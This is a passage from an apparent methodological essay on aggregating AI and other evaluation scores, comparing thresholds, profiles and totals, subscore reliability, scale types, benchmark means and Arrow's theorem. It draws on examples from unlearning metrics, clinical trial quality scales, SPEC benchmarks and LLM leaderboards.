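The measure is equally good in all three rows, but it looks worse the more thoroughly someone tests it. A developer who wants a high minimum could therefore run as few checks as possible. The effect is smaller if the errors tend to be correlated, for example because all the checks use the same test items.

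This means evaluators shouldn't compare minimums based on different numbers of checks without correcting for the error. It doesn't refute the weakest-link argument, which concerns the true scores.

### Three remedies and their costs

One remedy is to use confidence bounds, which take the error in each reading into account. The evaluator then has to decide whether an uncertain reading counts as a pass or a failure. If it counts as a pass, the measure fails only when a reading is clearly below 0.7. Suppose a measure has a true score of exactly 0.7 on all ten checks, and the evaluator wants at most a 5 percent chance of failing it. Only readings below about 0.57 can then count as failures, so some real weaknesses will be missed. If the true score on one check is 0.6, the measure will fail that check only about 28 percent of the time, and it would hardly ever fail a small, noisy check.

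The evaluator can instead require every reading to be significantly above 0.7, which at the usual 5 percent level means at least 0.78 on each check. A measure with true scores of 0.8 then has only a 1 percent chance of passing all ten. Four times as much test data would halve the standard error and raise that chance to 91 percent. The extra data seem worth collecting for a measure that will be used to certify the deletion of private data, because wrongly trusting a bad measure does more harm than rejecting a good one.

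Another remedy is to set tolerances in advance. Zhang and colleagues, for example, don't penalise an episode for a mismatch in length of up to 5 percent or two seconds, whichever is larger. Without a fixed tolerance, an evaluator can choose a threshold after seeing what would pass. Of the 12 unlearning metrics, ten pass with a threshold of 0.44 on every check, five pass at 0.5, and only Extraction Strength passes at 0.65. A threshold set in advance can still be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues describe their cut-offs as design choices not fitted to human judgements. Any threshold also separates nearly equal scores, such as 0.49 and 0.51 when the threshold is 0.5, even if the gap is well within the measurement error.

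The third remedy, probably the most useful, is to gate only the critical checks, as Lonkar proposes, and average the rest. In the example above, a sound measure passes 93 percent of the time with three gated checks, compared with 10 percent if all hundred checks are gates. A failure on any other check can still be hidden by a high average, so the evaluator has to choose the gates well.

Which checks should be gates depends on what someone will use the measure for. Every auditor of unlearning needs a faithful metric, so faithfulness should always be a gate. Relearning matters if outsiders can retrain the model, as they can when a company publishes its weights, but much less if the model stays on the company's servers. Truth Ratio, which is faithful but weak on relearning, could reasonably fail for a published model and pass for one that stays in-house.

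## The case for reporting a profile without a total

The main argument for a profile is that the checks measure different things, and different users, such as auditors of published models and auditors of in-house models, need different results. Readers who want a total can calculate one from the profile, but they can't recover the three component scores from Truth Ratio's composite score of 0.73.

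That last advantage is limited when the profile reports only averages, because readers can't calculate every total from them. For example, average scores for fluency and relevance are not enough to calculate AxBench's harmonic mean for each text.

*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a thesis on evaluating generative AI, argues for reporting distributions instead of single verdicts. One of its examples of a single verdict is an Anthropic chart that gives one accuracy figure for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. Someone who mainly needs honest answers learns little from that figure.

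### Supported, defeated and unresolved claims

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives a more basic reason to avoid a total. Evidence varies in strength, but how strong it needs to be depends on how much the claim covers and how serious a mistake would be. A good report may include an estimate with its margin of error, an assumption that turned out to be false, and a group of users whom nobody tested, and these have no common unit. Reynolds therefore labels each claim separately as supported, defeated or unresolved, and gives a reason for the label.

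Even two accurate percentages may not combine into a meaningful score. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of a benchmark's legal questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in memos from a legal research product. Multiplying the two gives 89 percent, which doesn't measure anything. If the product omits a controlling case (a precedent that decides the question) from a fifth of its memos, and the lawyers don't look for missing cases, then a fifth of the final memos are defective, even though both original results are still true.

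Reynolds works through a longer legal example with invented numbers. An employment-law group in Ontario wants software to draft research memos, which a lawyer then checks line by line. Each request is about either whether a termination clause is enforceable or how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. The group tests the software on 200 requests of each kind. For each request, the software also writes a second memo after testers insert irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. A memo is defective if a citation doesn't lead to a source, a cited passage doesn't support the statement it's cited for, or a controlling case is missing.

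The firm sets its rule before the test. It counts a claim as supported if the 95 percent upper bound on the defect rate after review is below 3 percent and no final memo has a citation that leads nowhere. It counts the claim as defeated if the lower bound is above 3 percent or any final memo has such a citation. Otherwise, the claim is unresolved.

| Request | Search results | Defects before review | Defects after review | Bound on final defect rate | Dead citations after review | Claim |
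|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | Ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause | Irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice | Ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice | Irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

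Two other claims remain unresolved, for different reasons. The firm has no results for later versions of the software. It also cannot tell whether the developer's benchmark score predicts defects in memos, because it tested only one system, so the score never varied.

If the firm relied on a pooled defect rate, it would rule out the one use that the evidence supports, because the rate across all 800 final memos is 5.6 percent. Pooling can also hide a high defect rate. If nine in ten requests concerned termination clauses, the average rate with ordinary search results would be 1.35 percent, well under the limit, even though 9 percent of the memos on notice would be defective.

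The labels lose information too, so Reynolds keeps the estimates beside them. One extra defect separates "supported" from "unresolved", and eight more altered memos without a defect would have brought the upper bound under 3 percent. However, a firm that kept adding memos until it passed would no longer have a true 95 percent bound. The firm also records the lawyers' time in minutes, separately from defects, and weighs them against each other only when it chooses between policies such as full drafting, search suggestions or no assistant.

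### Three sets of items with the same net change

A total can also hide what happened to individual test items. Reynolds considers N items that an evaluator scores twice, once normally and once under an altered condition, such as with irrelevant text in the prompt. If δ_i is the change in item i's score, the net change L and the instability I are:

L = (1/N) Σ δ_i

I = (1/N) Σ |δ_i|

Gains and losses cancel in L but not in I. Reynolds constructs three sets of 100 items, and each set has a net change of zero.

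| Set | Net change | Instability | Average drop in the worst tenth | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | No item changes |
| B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50 items gain 0.20 and 50 lose 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | No item changes, but ten have an expected loss of 0.80 in both conditions |

Set B is unstable, but its net change doesn't show this. Set C is completely stable but still dangerous, because its serious failures are present before and after. Measures of change can't detect those failures, so anyone deciding whether to deploy the system also needs to know the absolute size of the losses.

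Set B resembles real results. Reynolds cites data that Zhang, Koyejo and Yang released from tests in which they added irrelevant text to benchmark items. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median absolute net change was 0.0068, while the median instability was 0.0678, about ten times as large. The pairings share models and items, so they are not independent. Some of the instability may also be ordinary randomness in the models' answers, which tends to cancel out only in the net change. An evaluator can estimate that part by running the unaltered items twice.

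### Twenty-five quality scales for the same trials

Medical researchers have tested what happens when a total replaces a profile. Reviewers who pool the results of several clinical trials often want to trust the better ones more, and for years many used scales that add up points for good methods. Jüni and colleagues (1999) used 25 such scales to rate 17 trials comparing a newer form of the anti-clotting drug heparin with the standard form. For each scale, they pooled the trials rated high-quality separately from those rated low-quality.

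The answer depended on the scale. With seven scales, only the high-quality trials showed that the newer drug prevented more clots. With six, only the low-quality trials did, and with the other twelve the two groups gave similar results. The pooled relative risk in high-quality trials (the risk of a clot on the newer drug divided by the risk on the standard one) ranged from 0.63 to 0.90. Depending on the scale, a reviewer could therefore report a 37 percent reduction in risk or a 10 percent reduction that might be due to chance.

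This is strong evidence against trusting any one of these scales, but weaker evidence against totals in general. The scales differed in their items as well as their weights, and splitting 17 trials into two groups leaves so few in each that chance alone would produce some disagreement. Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000), in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials*, accepted that readers should be critical of how much the checklists differ. But they had changed their own list since 1991, and complained that Jüni and colleagues had used the 1991 version.

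The separate components didn't predict the results well either. Jüni and colleagues tested three. Two made no significant difference: whether the people assigning patients could foresee the next treatment, and how the trial handled patients who withdrew. Trials in which the assessors knew who had received which drug exaggerated the benefit by 35 percent on average, but the confidence interval ran from 1 to 57 percent (p = 0.046). If none of the three had any effect, at least one would still be significant at the 5 percent level about 14 percent of the time. According to *Quality of studies included*, a later analysis of 276 trials by Balk and colleagues found no association between treatment effects and either concealed assignment or double blinding. A profile shows which flaws a trial has, but not how much each one affects the results.

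Sander Greenland and O'Rourke explained in 2001 why quality scores perform poorly. Quality probably has many dimensions, which may not be additive and whose importance varies by application. They also showed that weighting trials by their scores would bias the pooled result even if quality had only one dimension. Suppose a sound trial gets a weight of 0.8, and a flawed trial that overstates the benefit by 12 percentage points gets 0.4. The weighted average overstates the benefit by 12 × 0.4/1.2, or 4 points. More trials of both kinds would reduce the random error but not the 4-point bias. Excluding the flawed trials removes the bias but reduces precision, so weighting is worthwhile only if it reduces random error by more than it adds bias.

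Greenland and O'Rourke preferred to model how each quality item affects the results, which takes more trials than many reviews contain. Suhail Doi has since defended quality scores. He argues that critics judge them by how well they track the size and direction of bias, and that ignoring quality throws away information. Cochrane sided with the critics, and an older edition of its handbook says that scales with a summary score are "emphatically discouraged".

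### Checks that come before the rest

A profile also lets a reader check some scores before deciding whether to interpret the others. Clinical psychologists do this with long personality questionnaires, which include validity scales to detect people who exaggerate, deny problems or answer without reading. If the scores on those scales are too high, the psychologist doesn't interpret the rest.

*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the method to language models' reports about their own answers, using 20 models and 524 items. After most answers, the model had to keep or withdraw its answer and say whether it would bet on being right. Cacioli calculated six indices, four of which have a fixed limit.

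| Index | What it measures | Invalid if |
|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers the model keeps | 0.95 or more |
| K | Share of wrong answers it bets on | – |
| F | Share it withdraws of items on which at least 85 percent of models keep their answers | 0.50 or more |
| Fp | Share of right answers it withdraws | 0.50 or more |
| RBS | Withdrawal rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones | above 0 |
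| TRIN | Share of its more common response, keep or withdraw | – |

A single breach makes a model's self-reports invalid, however good its other scores are. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B failed, and GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 12B got a warning. The correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged 0.18 among the 16 models that did not fail and -0.20 among the four that failed.

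The definitions guarantee part of this gap, so it isn't fully independent evidence that the screening works, although Cacioli treats it as such. If a model withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones, RBS is above zero and the correlation must be negative. Three of the four models failed on RBS. The screen passed an artificial respondent that kept 80 percent of its answers at random, so passing doesn't show that a model's self-reports are informative.

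DeepSeek-R1 accounts for nearly all of the negative average. Its correlation was -0.80, while the other three were close to zero. It withdrew 95 percent of its right answers and, by Cacioli's figures, only about 8 percent of its wrong ones. If its decisions were reversed, they would predict correctness far better than the typical valid model's. Blocking interpretation is sensible for the three models with no signal, but for DeepSeek-R1 it would discard a strong and very odd result that someone should investigate. Like a total, the label "invalid" hides this difference between the models, and the six indices side by side show it better.

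### When a separate score is too noisy to report

Each separate score uses less data than the total, so it may be too unreliable to add anything. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, the statistician Shelby Haberman (2008) proposed a test for exams that report a subscore for each part. A student's true subscore is the average the student would get over endless equivalent versions of that part. An examiner can estimate it from the observed subscore or from the total, and Haberman's test determines which estimate is better.

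The starting point is the error the examiner would make by giving every student the group average. The observed subscore reduces the mean squared error by a proportion equal to its reliability. The total reduces it by the square of its correlation with the true subscore. According to Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, a subscore has added value only if the first proportion is larger:

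reliability of the subscore > (correlation of the total with the true subscore)²

In *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, Feinberg and Wainer (2014) work through two real exams with six subscores each. The table shows four of the twelve subscores, with the ratios recalculated from the rounded figures.

| Subscore | Reliability | Error reduction from the total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
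| Medical residency exam, part 1 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 1.95 |
| Medical residency exam, part 2 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Medical residency exam, part 3 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Public health exam, part 1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.05 |

Only four of the twelve have a ratio above 1, and two of those are only just above it. For part 2 of the residency exam, the total score indicates a student's ability on that part better than the part 2 score does. Part 3 is more reliable, but it is so similar to the rest of the exam (a correlation of 0.97 after correcting for measurement error) that its score adds little information.

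Feinberg and Wainer also offer a shortcut for estimating the ratio before an exam goes live. The ratio is roughly 1.15 + 0.51r_1 - 0.67r_2, where r_1 is the subscore's reliability and r_2 is its corrected correlation with the rest of the exam. For part 1 of the public health exam, the formula gives 0.99, but the ratio is 1.05.

This is a serious objection to long profiles of AI benchmarks, because the benchmarks often rank models in much the same way. But the overlap can change. Reynolds cites an analysis by Krakauer in which a single component accounted for 92 percent of the variation across four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, but only 64 percent after reasoning models were introduced. A separate score for each benchmark therefore probably adds more information now than it did then.

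Haberman's test is harder to apply to validity checks. Faithfulness and relearning scores are negatively correlated across the 12 unlearning metrics, which suggests that each adds information, but 12 cases are too few to be sure. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that Haberman's test does not account for sampling error, and Sinharay showed how to add a significance test. Haberman's test also averages over all examinees, here the metrics, so a total might predict relearning scores well for most metrics but badly for the one an auditor wants to use.

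As a compromise, Haberman considered estimating each subscore from both the observed subscore and the total. This pulls a noisy subscore towards the value predicted from the total. It reduces error on average but also makes a real, unusual weakness look milder.

### Choosing without a total

Critics of profiles also expect readers to average the scores by eye, using unstated weights. Readers may instead ignore the scores. Higgins, Altman and colleagues (2011), in *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials*, warn that reviewers who pool every trial and only describe the risks of bias alongside the result may understate those risks in their conclusions. Their first principle is "Do not use quality scales", yet they say that reviewers need a summary judgement for each outcome to draw any conclusion. Reviewers have to decide which kinds of bias matter most,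 ideally before they start. Cochrane's later tool, RoB 2, made the summary rule more explicit.

Separate judgements can also be unreliable. Higgins and colleagues cite a study that measured agreement between assessors on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.32 for missing outcome data and 0.13 for selective reporting of results.

Long profiles also make selective quotation easier. Suppose two systems are equally good on 12 independent components. If a developer tests each component at the 5 percent level, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will show the developer's system significantly ahead, and the developer can then advertise that component. It helps to fix the list of components in advance and always print all of them, but anyone can still quote a single row.

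An auditor can choose without a total by ranking one candidate above another only if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. This is called dominance, and it requires no weights. Extraction Strength dominates six of the other 11 unlearning metrics, so the auditor can drop those six and choose among Extraction Strength, Truth Ratio, Paraphrased Probability, Probability, MinK and LOSS.

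Dominance rules out too few candidates. MinK and LOSS remain only because they score 0.93 for faithfulness and Extraction Strength scores 0.92. If the auditor treats differences of up to 0.02 as ties, MinK, LOSS and Probability drop out, leaving three candidates. Dominance also quickly becomes rarer as components are added. For two systems whose results are unrelated across components, the chance that one dominates the other is 25 percent with three components and 0.2 percent with ten.

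Users can settle the remaining choice with their own weights. If an auditor cares only about faithfulness and relearning and takes a weighted arithmetic mean, Truth Ratio comes first when relearning has less than about 11 percent of the weight, Extraction Strength when it has between about 11 and 41 percent, and Paraphrased Probability when it has more. Publishing these ranges is more useful than publishing one ranking, because auditors with only a rough idea of their priorities can see whether the exact weights would change their choice. Gates are still needed, because an auditor who puts half the weight on relearning would choose Paraphrased Probability, the least faithful of the 12 metrics.

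### Failures inside a component

Each score in a profile is usually an average too, so it can hide failures just as a total can. For example, Truth Ratio's 0.43 for relearning pools models from several unlearning methods. An auditor who uses only one of those methods can't tell from the profile whether Truth Ratio works for that method. Reynolds makes the same point about separate scores for domains such as law and mathematics, which can hide items that reverse or keep failing.

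*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the results for every test item, with the item's content, the model's response and the test conditions. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items.

One of its analyses shows that a component score can also hide information. Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, is meant to measure basic deduction. A typical item says that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the items by which models got them right and found that items in the same group mostly had the same correct answer. The answer was "sheep" for every item in one group and "wolf" for almost every item in another. Models' scores therefore seem to depend partly on which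 animals they tend to name. Neither an overall accuracy for deduction nor a profile that lists deduction beside other abilities would show this.

Item-level release takes extra work, though most of it is converting and checking responses that already exist once an evaluation has run. Published items can also end up in training data and spoil the test. The paper suggests keeping some items secret, checking who gets access, or waiting for a fixed period before release. Waiting protects the test while its results matter most, but it delays outside scrutiny for just as long. Reynolds also suggests giving independent auditors secure access, which avoids the delay but leaves everyone else relying on the auditors' account of what the items show.

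## Whether the component scores share a scale

An evaluator who averages faithfulness and relearning scores has to decide whether 0.1 on one is worth as much as 0.1 on the other, because every mean treats the numbers as comparable. This is easy to overlook when all the scores run from 0 to 1. An evaluator who reports the scores as a profile doesn't have to decide this.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

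Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, call a statement about measurements meaningful if no permitted change of scale changes whether it is true. On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so any relabelling that keeps the order is permitted. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, both the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice 40, but the same temperatures in Celsius are 26.7 and 4.4, so "twice as hot" is not meaningful. On a ratio scale, such as mass, only the unit is arbitrary. Comparing arithmetic means is meaningful on interval and ratio scales but not on ordinal scales, where comparing medians is still meaningful.

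COSMIN's ratings, from inadequate to very good, are ordinal. A pass rate is more like a ratio scale, since 0 means no passes and 0.8 is twice 0.4. Faithfulness is an area under the curve (AUC), where guessing scores 0.5. Rescaling an AUC of A to 2A - 1 moves guessing to 0, so the zero point is partly a matter of choice, as on an interval scale.

Correlations have no units, but averaging them still involves a choice of scale, because equal steps in correlation need not be equal steps in validity. Suppose one metric correlates at 0.9 and 0.3 with two accepted measures, and another correlates at 0.65 with both. The second has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.60. Researchers often square a correlation to get the share of variation that two measures have in common, and averaging the squares puts the first metric ahead, 0.45 to 0.42.

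### Rankings that survive a change of unit

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which aggregation rules give the same ranking after any permitted change of unit. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, explains the results using Dutch pollution figures. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean of the two numbers falls from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have fallen. But a kiloton of phosphorus over-fertilises water and soil about as much as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so a researcher could equally well record the phosphorus as the equivalent of 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen. The mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls by 1.8 percent with either unit.

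Multiplying one component by a constant multiplies every geometric mean by the same factor, so the order stays the same. In an arithmetic mean, multiplying a component by a constant changes how much that component counts. The table gives the main results, which also assume some mild conditions, for example that tiny changes in the components don't change the ranking abruptly.

| What the evaluator may change | Rules whose rankings survive |
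|---|---|
| Each component's unit and zero point, separately | Ranking by one component alone |
| Each zero point separately, but one unit for all | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| Each unit separately, with fixed zero points | Weighted geometric mean |
| One unit for all, with fixed zero points | Any weighted power mean |

Ebert and Welsch (2003), in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, give an example of why the arithmetic mean needs a shared unit. On one day Berlin is 20°C and New York is 81.5°F, and on another Berlin is 30°C and New York is 64.4°F. The average of the raw numbers falls from 50.75 to 47.2, but when both temperatures are in Celsius, the average rises from 23.75 to 24 degrees.

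Combining validity checks with a geometric mean protects the ranking only against changes of unit, so the ranking can change when a score's zero point moves. Paraphrased Probability ranks above Truth Ratio by geometric mean, 0.75 to 0.72. If the evaluator rescales faithfulness so that guessing scores 0, Truth Ratio leads 0.71 to 0.63.

Counting failures instead of passes can also reverse a ranking by geometric mean. For example, one measure might pass 99 percent of one set of tests and 80 percent of another, while a second measure passes 90 percent of both. The first measure's geometric mean pass rate is 0.89, slightly worse than the second's 0.90. But its geometric mean failure rate is 0.045, less than half the second's 0.10. The arithmetic mean ranks the second measure slightly higher either way.

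An evaluator who considers every unit and zero point arbitrary can't combine the checks at all (first row of the table). To use a mean, the evaluator has to defend a particular range for each check. Scientific research sometimes provides a conversion factor, as it does for phosphorus and nitrogen, but nobody has one for faithfulness and relearning.

### A range that depends on the candidates

Many evaluators set the ranges from the data. In min-max normalisation, the worst candidate on each check gets 0 and the best gets 1:

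normalised score = (x - lowest) / (highest - lowest)

Welsch objects to min-max normalisation because the lowest and highest values can change whenever new data arrive. Leaving out one of the 12 unlearning metrics can reverse the order of two others. The next table shows the arithmetic mean of the three checks after min-max normalisation, with and without Paraphrased Probability in the set of metrics.

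| Metric and set | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, all 12 metrics | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Probability, all 12 metrics | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE, 11 metrics | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Probability, 11 metrics | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Paraphrased Probability sets one end of the range for both faithfulness and relearning. Removing it shrinks both ranges, so a given difference in relearning counts almost twice as much. ROUGE drops from fifth of 12 to ninth of 11, even though its original scores don't change.

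Fixed limits from outside the data prevent this, such as the "goalposts" that the Human Development Index uses. For the AUC, 0.5 and 1 are natural limits. Relearning has a natural maximum, but a score of 0 would require the baseline model to learn nothing when researchers train it on the facts, which is hardly possible. Much of the lower range may therefore go unused, and a low relearning score may indicate a worse result than the same score on another check.

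Welsch concedes that outside limits are always somewhat arbitrary. When no range is clearly right, Welsch suggests computing many versions of the index and reporting how many show an improvement.

### The dispute over computer benchmarks

Computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about how to average a machine's results on several test programs. They measure seconds and operations, which have clear units, so their problem should be easier than combining validity checks.

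Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for times divided by those of a reference machine. In one of their examples, machine X takes 20 units of time on one program and 40 on another, and machine Y takes 10 and 80. With X as the reference, Y's times become 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25 percent slower. With Y as the reference, X looks 25 percent slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

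Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". For Smith, the faster computer is the one that finishes the same work sooner. X finishes both programs in 60 units of time and Y in 90, yet the geometric mean rates them equal. With the original example's program weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the geometric mean puts Y ahead, at 23.0 to X's 26.4, although Y's weighted time is longer, at 38 to X's 28.

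Smith preferred total time or, for speeds, the harmonic mean. In the example below, each program requires 100 million operations, and the speeds are in millions of operations per second.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Time for program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
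| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Only the harmonic mean of the programs' speeds agrees with total time. If each of n programs performs F operations and program i takes T_i seconds, program i's speed is F/T_i. The harmonic mean of these speeds is nF/ΣT_i, the total number of operations divided by the total time.

John pointed out in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance* that this result depends on the programs doing equal amounts of work. If a user instead runs each kind of program for half the day, the arithmetic mean is correct. Computer 1 then completes nine times as many operations as Computer 2, although it took nine times as long on the fixed job. For any rate A/B, such as operations per second, John's general rule is to use the harmonic mean if A is the same for every program and the arithmetic mean if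 B is the same. In other cases, either mean works with suitable weights.

Even specialists have confused the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean. In 1995 a group at the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes computer benchmarks, chose a weighted geometric mean for a graphics test that measures frames per second. Licea-Kane wrote in *Weighted Geometric Mean Selected for SPECviewperf® Composite Numbers* that the result is what you would get by running the tests for a total of 100 seconds, divided between them according to their weights, but that describes the weighted arithmetic mean. Two equally weighted tests that run at 1 and 100 frames per second would produce 5,050 frames in 100 seconds, or 50.5 per second, while their geometric mean is 10.

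Licea-Kane's better argument was that making the slow test 10 percent faster raises the arithmetic mean by only 0.1 percent, while the same improvement to the fast test raises it by about 10 percent. Someone who thinks the two improvements are equally valuable should use the geometric mean.

In *War of the Benchmark Means*, John Mashey (2004) proposed a way to reconcile competing views on which mean to use. People who know their workload can calculate how long a machine will take to run it, while others can treat the test programs as a sample of the programs they might run and estimate the typical ratio between two machines' speeds, with a margin of error. If the logarithms of those ratios follow a normal distribution, the geometric mean is the natural estimate. *Summarizing performance is no mean feat* (Mashey, 2005) calls these the algebraic and statistical approaches.

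The dispute resumed in 2024, when Eeckhout argued for the harmonic mean again. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, rejects the statistical defence of the geometric mean but still recommends that mean for benchmark suites. Nematallah argues that the distribution of results is irrelevant because a buyer comparing two machines is not estimating a typical value. The buyer should first decide what quantity to raise or lower, such as total running time. If equal percentage changes in that quantity matter equally, the geometric mean is right. If equal absolute changes matter equally, the right mean is arithmetic when the measured figure is proportional to the quantity and harmonic when it is inversely proportional. Nematallah reviews 12 earlier positions and finds that seven conflict with this scheme and two agree with it for the wrong reasons.

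Nematallah also compares the arithmetic and harmonic means of SPEC results for more than 9,000 machines. The two means are strongly correlated, but the Supermicro 5019C-WR has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than the NEC Express5800, while the NEC's harmonic mean is 19 percent higher. The choice of mean can therefore change which machine a buyer prefers, but one example from over 40 million possible pairs isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

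The paper aims to settle the question "once and for all", but it can't determine what users want. Nematallah recommends the geometric mean for SPEC because a test program's running time doesn't reflect its importance. On the Supermicro, one program takes 503 seconds and another 113, but that doesn't make the first 4.5 times as important. This reasoning is sensible when buyers' needs are unknown, but a buyer who will run those programs one after another should still add up the times.

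The quantity of interest usually determines which mean to use, but with validity checks that quantity is normally left unstated. An auditor could choose one, such as the expected number of wrong decisions per thousand audits, then estimate how many each weakness causes and add up the estimates. The estimates would be difficult to make, but without such a quantity it is unclear what Truth Ratio's score of 0.73 is an average of.

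### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

Evaluators can avoid comparing scales by using only each check's ranking of the candidates. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) suggests this for benchmarks that mix unlike metrics, such as performance and computational efficiency. It treats the tests as voters and the AI systems as candidates. Under the Borda rule, for example, a candidate gets one point on each test for every rival it beats.

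Another method compares candidates in pairs and prefers the one that wins on more checks. For three of the unlearning metrics, the results form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all of them. Jailbreak ROUGE beats Probability on faithfulness and quantisation, Probability beats ROUGE on faithfulness and relearning, and ROUGE beats Jailbreak ROUGE on quantisation and relearning. The cycle depends on Jailbreak ROUGE's lead of 0.01 over Probability in faithfulness, which counts as much as Probability's lead of 0.25 in relearning.

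Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 shows that the difficulty is general. With at least three candidates and two checks, no rule that uses only rankings can turn every possible set of them into a complete, consistent overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If every check ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the checks rank those two, whatever other candidates are present.
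- No single check always decides the order.

The arithmetic mean of fixed scores meets all three conditions. The theorem doesn't rule it out because the mean uses the size of the differences between scores, which requires a shared scale. If each check's unit and zero point are arbitrary, the scores have no such scale, and by Ebert and Welsch's result the only option left is again to rank by one component.

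The Borda rule avoids cycles but breaks the second condition. Rofin and colleagues added systems to a leaderboard one at a time, in random order, using the 30 systems listed for GLUE, a set of language tasks. New systems changed the order of those already on the leaderboard an average of about eight times per run under the Borda rule, about three times under the Copeland rule, which subtracts each system's pairwise losses from its wins, and never under the arithmetic mean.

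In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) show that adding a model to a ranking can reverse the order of two others. They used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and ranked 15 models on history questions by their average rank for accuracy, speed and output length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was the least accurate model but was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus lost a place on speed and fell to fifth overall, while GPT-3.5 rose to fourth. They found changes of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects. Pairwise majorities did no better. A search over sets of three metrics found cycles in 51 subjects.

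In 2024 Zhang and Hardt used Arrow's theorem to analyse benchmarks with many tasks, and highlighted a trade-off between diversity and stability. If all the tasks rank the models the same way, adding a model cannot change the order of the others. The more the tasks disagree, the more an irrelevant change like this can alter the result. This is awkward for validity checks, because evaluators run several in order to detect different kinds of error.

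### Conditions that prevent cycles

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, but real metrics may never produce the troublesome ones. Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns in the rankings under which majority rule is guaranteed to give a consistent ranking and satisfy Arrow's other conditions. The first two guarantee this only when the number of metrics is odd.

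Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be lined up so that, on every metric, results get worse in both directions from that metric's best model. On questions about human ageing, for instance, a newer GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older GPT-4 did best on output length. All three rankings fit the pattern when the older GPT-4 is in the middle of the line. The older GPT-4 beat each of the other models on two of the three metrics.

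Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more models splits into two groups such that each metric places one group entirely above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is better. Rankings can be group-separable when some models are both slower and less accurate than the rest. The strictest pattern is near-consensus, where any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

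Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, for a total of 3,486 combinations. The metrics were four versions of accuracy and two measures of efficiency (running time and output length). The table shows how often each pattern held in all 57 subjects.

| Pattern | All combinations | Accuracy metrics only | At least one efficiency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 40.9% | 99.0% | 33.1% |
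| Group-separable | 34.7% | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| Near-consensus | 13.2% | 79.3% | 4.3% |

At least one pattern held throughout in 46.5 percent of combinations. The high figures for accuracy are unsurprising, because its four versions differ mainly in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow in an answer. Metrics that nearly duplicate each other are easy to combine, though there is little reason to do so. Most of the model sets were also small. Of the 83 sets, 60 were random groups of three to five models, and all three patterns became rarer as the sets grew.

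The patterns are sufficient for a consistent majority ranking but not necessary, and majorities often produced one without them. They did so in 94 percent of cases when each subject was counted separately, compared with 67 percent for random rankings. When Gordienko and colleagues combined one accuracy metric with both efficiency metrics, the figure was 81 percent. That combination is probably the closest to a set of validity checks, since its metrics measure quite different things.

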